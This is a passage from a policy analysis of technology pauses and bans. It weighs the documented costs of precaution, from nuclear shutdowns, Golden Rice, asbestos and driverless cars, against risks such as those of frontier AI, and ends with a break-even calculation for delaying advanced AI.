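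| GM crops | A few seed companies | Defined in law | Conventional seed | Labelling rules, or proof of no harm | Approvals resumed after six years; many national bans |
| CFCs | A few large producers | Listed chemicals | HFCs and others | None, but regular reviews | Ozone layer recovering |
| Gain-of-function | Few laboratories, many on federal grants | Redrawn several times | Partial, such as work on weakened viruses | A new policy | First pause lifted, second still in force |
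| Mirror bacteria | Very few laboratories | Clear for organisms, disputed for ribosomes | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Compelling evidence of safety | Nobody known to be trying |

The CFC phase-out and the recombinant DNA pause went best, and both had few actors, a clear boundary and a substitute. The ban on blinding lasers fits the same pattern, since armies kept their other weapons. But five chosen cases cannot show that these features caused the success. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so at least 11 combinations do not appear in the sample. The selection is also biased towards famous halts, because a pause that collapses within a month leaves few records. The GM halt had all four features, at least nominally, yet it ended in a trade dispute and bans in some countries but not others.

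A ban on frontier models looks partly enforceable, because only a few companies can train them, as only a few could make CFCs at scale. But the NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines because it paid for the research, whereas investors and customers fund frontier models. Refusing grants would hardly affect these companies, so a government would need a law, or control over something they must buy, such as advanced chips. Home robots will probably have many makers, but each robot is a physical product that inspectors can stop at the border or remove from shops.

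A ban on AI or robots would be harder to define than a ban on CFCs. A chemist can tell whether a gas is a CFC, but courts would have to decide whether a model outperforms people in "most domains". A compute threshold is more precise, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. For robots, regulators could avoid defining "uncontrollable" by setting physical limits, such as a maximum weight, speed or force near people.

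The lack of a substitute may be the biggest obstacle to banning or pausing frontier models. HFC-134a could cool a refrigerator about as well as the gas it replaced. Specialised AI can replace a general model for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but customers pay for a frontier model largely because it does many different things, so its developer, unlike DuPont, has no replacement to sell. A household that cannot buy NEO could still buy a weaker robot or a dishwasher, or hire someone for a few hours, though none of these does everything NEO might.

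### Exit conditions for robots and frontier models

The recombinant DNA pause ended quickly partly because its exit condition included a meeting date. Ending the gain-of-function pauses depended on officials writing a policy, which they were slow to do. The AI pause in the Sanders bill has the same weakness. The GM halt shows another risk. If the condition for ending a halt has little to do with the original fear, new evidence about the danger cannot end it.

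A city can make the end of a pause on delivery robots depend on evidence. Suppose vans injure one pedestrian per 100,000 hours of deliveries, and the city will lift the pause once robots prove at least as safe. If the robots injure nobody in *n* hours, the city can be 95% confident that their true injury rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. They would need 300,000 hours without an injury to meet the condition. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to log those hours, so the condition is demanding but achievable.

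Nobody can count accidents in this way for superintelligence, because people might not recover from the first one. The 2025 statement's condition, a broad scientific consensus on safety, at least concerns the danger itself. Scientists can safely gather some of the evidence on mirror life by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test control methods on weaker models, though the results may not hold for stronger ones.

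## What caution and delay have cost

Hardly anyone measured the losses from halting recombinant DNA or gain-of-function research. The effects of closing nuclear reactors are better documented. Japan and Germany closed reactors after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, and other power stations had to replace the lost electricity, so economists could track the effects on prices, air pollution and deaths.

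### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but much less in others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use and health. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper attributes about 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities are home to 28% of the population, and if the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

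They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, mainly because the evacuation had killed some 1,200 people and radiation was expected to kill few. That comparison does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened, but it lowered the chance of another, and a count of past deaths leaves out that benefit.

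The estimate also depends on people having used less electricity because prices were high, at a time when the government was asking everyone to save power. Heat-related deaths fell by 5% to 9% in the prefectures that cut their consumption most, even though saving electricity in summer might have been expected to increase them.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from the country's power plants to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

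| Effect of the German closures | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution, about 1,100 a year | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total, with rounding | 12.2 |

Most of the total comes from valuing each life at $7.9 million. Using $3 million, one of the lowest German figures the economists had seen, reduces the total to $6.4 billion. When they estimated pollution using data from monitoring stations near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths halved. In the journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

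Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so the closures would pay for themselves only if Germany otherwise had a one-in-three chance of such a disaster. On the journal version's lowest figure, the chance would still have to be roughly one in ten. They cite an estimate for all the world's reactors that implies a chance of no more than about 1% for Germany's share over that period.

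Later estimates of the harm vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* gives 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both of its figures are about four times as high, which suggests that the estimates differ mainly in how much extra coal Germany burned, rather than in how deadly the smoke is. On either estimate, the closures appear to have done serious harm, though much of it arose because Germany closed reactors before coal plants.

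### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Too little vitamin A can blind or kill a child. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that ten years' delay had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life by 2012. They used the pessimistic version of an earlier forecast of how much illness the rice would prevent, and assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. Without discounting later years, the loss was about two million years of healthy life, or 204,000 for each year of delay.

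Their other well-known figure, $199 million a year, is an estimate of how much harm the Indian government must have expected from Golden Rice for waiting to make sense, not a measured cost. Using Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about choices that cannot be undone, they calculated a total of at least $1.7 billion, which they spread over ten years and took as a sign of the opposition's power. But a government that waited out of indifference, or because the rice was not ready, need not have expected any such harm.

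The main dispute is whether Golden Rice was ready. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the idea that it was basically ready in 2002 "silly". They point out that in 2017 the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) still had to turn it into varieties suitable for Asia. Breeders had trouble matching the yields of ordinary rice, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reported that IRRI had not applied for approval after more than 14 years of work in the Philippines.

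Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Each genetically modified line needed its own approval, so breeders worked on one line at a time when they might have developed several at once. That is plausible, but it makes the harm from regulation much harder to measure, because nobody knows how quickly breeders would have succeeded without it. If the rice would have been ready later than 2002, each year of difference removes about 204,000 healthy years of life from the undiscounted total. If it could not have been ready before 2012 under any rules, regulation did no harm in that decade.

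The effect of caution is clearer in the Philippines. Regulators approved commercial planting of Golden Rice in 2021 and farmers harvested a crop the next year, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety. Any children who go without vitamin A because of that ruling are harmed by caution. Their number depends on how many farmers would have grown the rice. Stone and Glover, who did research with more than 115 farmers, doubt that many would have.

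### Asbestos, lead and the ozone layer

The best-known collection of missed dangers is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. According to the *Introduction* (2013) to the second volume, the first examined past hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. One of these hazards was asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

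A Dutch study that the agency cited in 2001 estimated the harm done by part of that delay. By 1965 doctors had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but the Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993. The study projected that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved €19 billion in compensation and in removing asbestos from buildings. These figures are projections, and they leave out what builders would have paid for other materials during those 28 years, but the materials would have had to be very expensive to outweigh the benefits.

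Lead in petrol harmed far more people, but each of them less severely. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, mostly from petrol, an average of two to three points each. They combined blood tests with records of petrol use and applied a known relationship between lead and test scores. The total is approximate because they had to reconstruct exposure for decades in which nobody took national blood samples.

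Acting in time can prevent a great deal of harm. A presentation by CHE (2013), a network of environmental health researchers, reports a United Nations estimate that controls on CFCs since 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The estimate compares the actual world with one in which no government ever restricted CFCs, even after people began to go blind, so it probably overstates what the Montreal Protocol alone achieved.

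For four of these cases, a rough annual rate makes the sizes easier to compare.

| Case | Error | Estimated loss per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese reactors, 2011–14 | Possible false alarm | 9 deaths |
| German reactors, 2011–17 | Possible false alarm | 14 deaths |
| Golden Rice in India, 2002–12 | Possible false alarm | 170 healthy years of life |
| Dutch asbestos, 1969–2030 | Missed danger | 34 victims |

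The asbestos rate is higher than the reactor rates, though not vastly, and the losses differ more in how long they last. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, which would have started to reduce the harm from high prices. Dutch people are still dying from asbestos they breathed in before 1993, because mesothelioma can take 40 years to appear. An off switch would not have helped them, and if a machine's harm appeared that late, only a precaution taken before the evidence was complete could prevent most of it.

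### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the first volume of *Late lessons*, the editors invited industry to send examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, identified 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted only four as real false alarms, meaning that a regulator had acted and later evidence had shown with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

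| Classification | Example | Why it did or did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk, about a third of cases | Acid rain | It damaged some mountain forests |
| Evidence unsettled, about a third | Mobile phones and brain cancer | Long-term studies were lacking |
| No regulation | Measles vaccine and autism | Parents acted, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine |
| Too narrow a view of the risk | American nuclear power | Critics ignored waste and cost |
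| One risk traded for another | Nitrites in bacon | A ban might have increased botulism |
| Confirmed false alarm, four cases | Saccharin | Regulators wrongly suspected that it caused cancer in people |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their definition of a false alarm weakens that conclusion because it excludes overreactions to risks that are real but small. Since reactors can melt down, Germany's reactor closures would not count as a false alarm even if they killed a thousand people a year for almost no benefit. The standard of proof is also high, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Some of the unsettled cases may have become clearer since then. In 2024, a review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

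The 88 cases were decisions and scares that critics had chosen to complain about, many of them taken from the same few books, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for regulators either. Not all four resemble a ban on a new machine. In one, American officials urged farmers to plant more maize because they expected a crop disease to return. In another, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came.

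The flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can still be a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. A vaccine that worked perfectly was therefore worth buying if the chance of another pandemic as costly as the one in 1968 was above about 3.5%.

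But one of the officials' advisers suggested a less drastic precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long, and the committee hardly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had the injection before the programme stopped, and some died of its side effects. A company that has built and tested an off switch, but has not yet used it, is in much the same position as a government that has stockpiled a vaccine.

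### Driverless cars that are slightly safer than people

Driverless cars raise the question of delay more directly than rice or reactors, because the alternative, human driving, kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They simulated deaths under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

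Over 30 years, letting driverless cars onto the road early saved more lives than waiting in every case modeled, and in some cases the difference was more than half a million lives. Over 15 years, it saved more in nearly every case. This result follows closely from the model's structure. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and experience on the road only improves them, each year of use saves lives. If they did a tenth of American driving, cars that were 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save 3,600. A government that waited ten years for the better cars would miss the chance to save 4,000 lives, and would gain nothing by waiting unless early use would have slowed the improvement.

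Kalra and Groves recognised that this could happen if a few horrifying crashes turned the public against the cars. A ban after such a backlash might lead to more deaths than the early start had prevented. It is also hard to know that a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock had earlier calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Showing a small improvement would take billions of miles. Officials who allow the cars on the road once they are 10% safer are therefore relying on less direct evidence, such as minor crashes and simulations.

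By the end of June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. If those figures are right, the cars have already passed RAND's middle standard for injuries, and a city that keeps them out as a precaution probably has more injuries as a result.

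Waymo's own staff made the comparison, though the company must report crashes to the government, which makes a serious accident hard to hide. The cars drove mostly on city streets in mild climates. They had not driven far enough for a useful comparison of death rates, since human drivers nationally would have caused only about one death over that distance. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars. A car operated by Cruise, which had a licence in the same city, dragged a pedestrian underneath it.

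Waymo built this record by expanding in stages, rather than by waiting or launching without restrictions. It started with test drivers and a few suburbs, and in California it needed a permit for each stage. Regular use still revealed faults that tests had missed. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars in Texas had driven past stopped school buses, when children might have been getting off.

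A regulator can't yet repeat the exercise for NEO, because no one counts how many scalds and falls people have per thousand hours of housework, the way police record road deaths per mile. Collecting that figure would be cheap, and without it a regulator could not tell whether a robot was 10% safer than its owner or 10% more dangerous.

### How rules change a company's plans

According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, vested interests that see short-term economic costs strongly oppose precaution. Those costs can also prevent a useful product from being developed. Suppose a start-up could spend $10 million developing a robot that helps people out of bed, with a 30% chance of earning $40 million in revenue. The expected revenue is $12 million, so the project is just worth doing. The table shows how different rules affect the project.

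| Rule | Expected profit, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2.0 |
| Approval delays sales by a year, at 10% interest | 0.3 × 36.4 − 10 = 0.9 |
| One chance in five that officials refuse the finished robot | 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4 |
| Tests cost $3 million, whatever the sales | 12 − 13 = −1.0 |
| Tests cost $3 million, but approval raises revenue to $55 million | 0.3 × 55 − 13 = 3.5 |

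The delay reduces the profit, and the risk of refusal eliminates it, even though officials would probably approve the robot. The cost of tests is fixed, so it matters little to a manufacturer that expects to sell a billion dollars' worth of robots, but it keeps the start-up out of the market. That leaves the large manufacturer with one fewer competitor, which is a reason to be suspicious when big companies ask for licensing. A company may still want a rule, as the last row shows, because the test can bring in more than it costs if hospitals will not buy an untested robot.

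Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, as measured by patents, and responded less when demand for their products grew. A firm with 49 employees has little reason to invent something that would require hiring more people, because it would then have to follow the extra rules. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation in France by about 5%. The loss was in small improvements, with no similar effect on radical inventions.

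These were labour rules, so the 5% should not be applied to safety rules for robots. But AI laws also use thresholds, such as 10²⁵ training operations or $500 million in revenue, and developers may stop just below those too. Smaller models are not always safer, because a developer might put its effort into making a model below the limit as capable as possible.

The effects on the entry of new products can be much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The economists estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

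Few people missed most of the apps that disappeared. The loss comes mainly from apps that were never written, since some would have become popular, though nobody could have predicted which. That part of the estimate depends on a model of how developers and users behave. The comparison is also largely between the years before and after the law, because the law affected developers all over the world and left few to compare them with. The economists did not try to value the privacy that people gained, so their figure does not show whether the law was worthwhile overall.

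Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) separates the effects of strict rules from those of unclear ones. She studied high-risk medical devices in the United States, such as heart implants, which need approval before sale. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than those that followed. She estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely than large ones to go first.

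The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank considerably once regulators published objective guidelines. Regulators could therefore have avoided much of the delay without lowering the standard of safety. Makers of humanoid robots have to argue from general principles until the new ISO standard appears, so the first of them will probably wait longer while regulators learn what to require.

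There is less evidence that clear rules make customers more willing to buy. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* quotes a British government group's view that visible controls on risk encourage innovation by giving people confidence, but the group's view is an argument, not a measured effect. The same chapter reports critics' complaint that the precautionary principle itself creates legal uncertainty. The same law could create uncertainty while officials work out what it means, then confidence once they have.

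Leaving safety to the courts can also hold back innovation. After an American maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Suppliers of similar materials stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Thierer prefers lawsuits to licences because lawsuits leave companies free to try things, but a company that makes motors for home robots might be less afraid of a test whose requirements it knows than of a jury verdict it can't predict.

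### Whether restraint hands the lead to others

A company or country that holds back may also lose business to one that does not. In 2012, after years of European resistance to modified crops, the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. ITIF's president predicts a similar but more dangerous outcome if the United States bans superintelligence and China does not.

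A delay at Anthropic is a small test of what is lost through restraint. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

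In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, was two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a model and nobody will be able to check it, but one would expect a small effect when one company postpones one training run while its competitors and its own researchers carry on.

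If, as estimated, six weeks of restraint changes the date of dangerous AI by only a few days, it can't have given rivals much of an advantage in reaching it, but the world has also gained very little time. The value of the restraint depends almost entirely on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. Fixing a serious security hole, for example, would be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived at almost the same time. OpenAI and Google are the most likely to benefit commercially, since they are closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese company is.

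Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) suggests that even if every American company paused, China could not quickly take advantage by building bigger data centres. Epoch estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips need more energy to do the same work. Even if the Chinese site's capacity multiplied by 2.5 every year, it would take almost three years to match Colossus 2's present capacity.

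That comparison covers only one site in each country, and Chinese companies can also use other computers, including rented ones abroad. It also compares computers, not models. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, despite the difference in computing power. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a six-week pause by all American developers would use up about a quarter of it, and a year's pause would use up all of it. But they might slow down too, because copying a method that somebody else has shown to work is easier than finding the next one.

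The argument that a country will lose its lead to a rival if it pauses is weak against short pauses and strong against a permanent ban in one country. For pauses of intermediate length, its strength depends on the size of the lead when the pause begins, which is a reason to agree on the conditions for a pause before the race is close. The argument also applies only if the rival wants to continue. Biologists in other countries observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research because they shared the fear that had prompted it, although nobody could have forced them to.

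### Harms with no past cases to count

All these studies rely on counting something that happened repeatedly, such as cold days, crashes or new apps. Ozone loss came closest to a worldwide harm, but people had decades to notice it, and chemistry would reverse it. No one has measured the cost of a harm that is both worldwide and permanent.

The break-even method that Jarvis and colleagues used for German reactors can also be applied to AI. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost 1% of the world's output, or about $1.2 trillion, and that 600,000 people would die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured. At $1 million a life, the delay would cost $1.8 trillion in total, while the deaths of all eight billion people alive would cost $8,000 trillion. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points, or one in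 4,400.

Someone who thinks that a year of safety research would reduce the risk by one percentage point should accept a delay that does more than 40 times as much harm. Anyone who expects the year to be wasted, or expects less careful developers to use it to catch up, should refuse even a delay that does little harm. Economists could compare the break-even chance for Germany with the record of several hundred reactors over half a century, but they have no such record for superintelligence.
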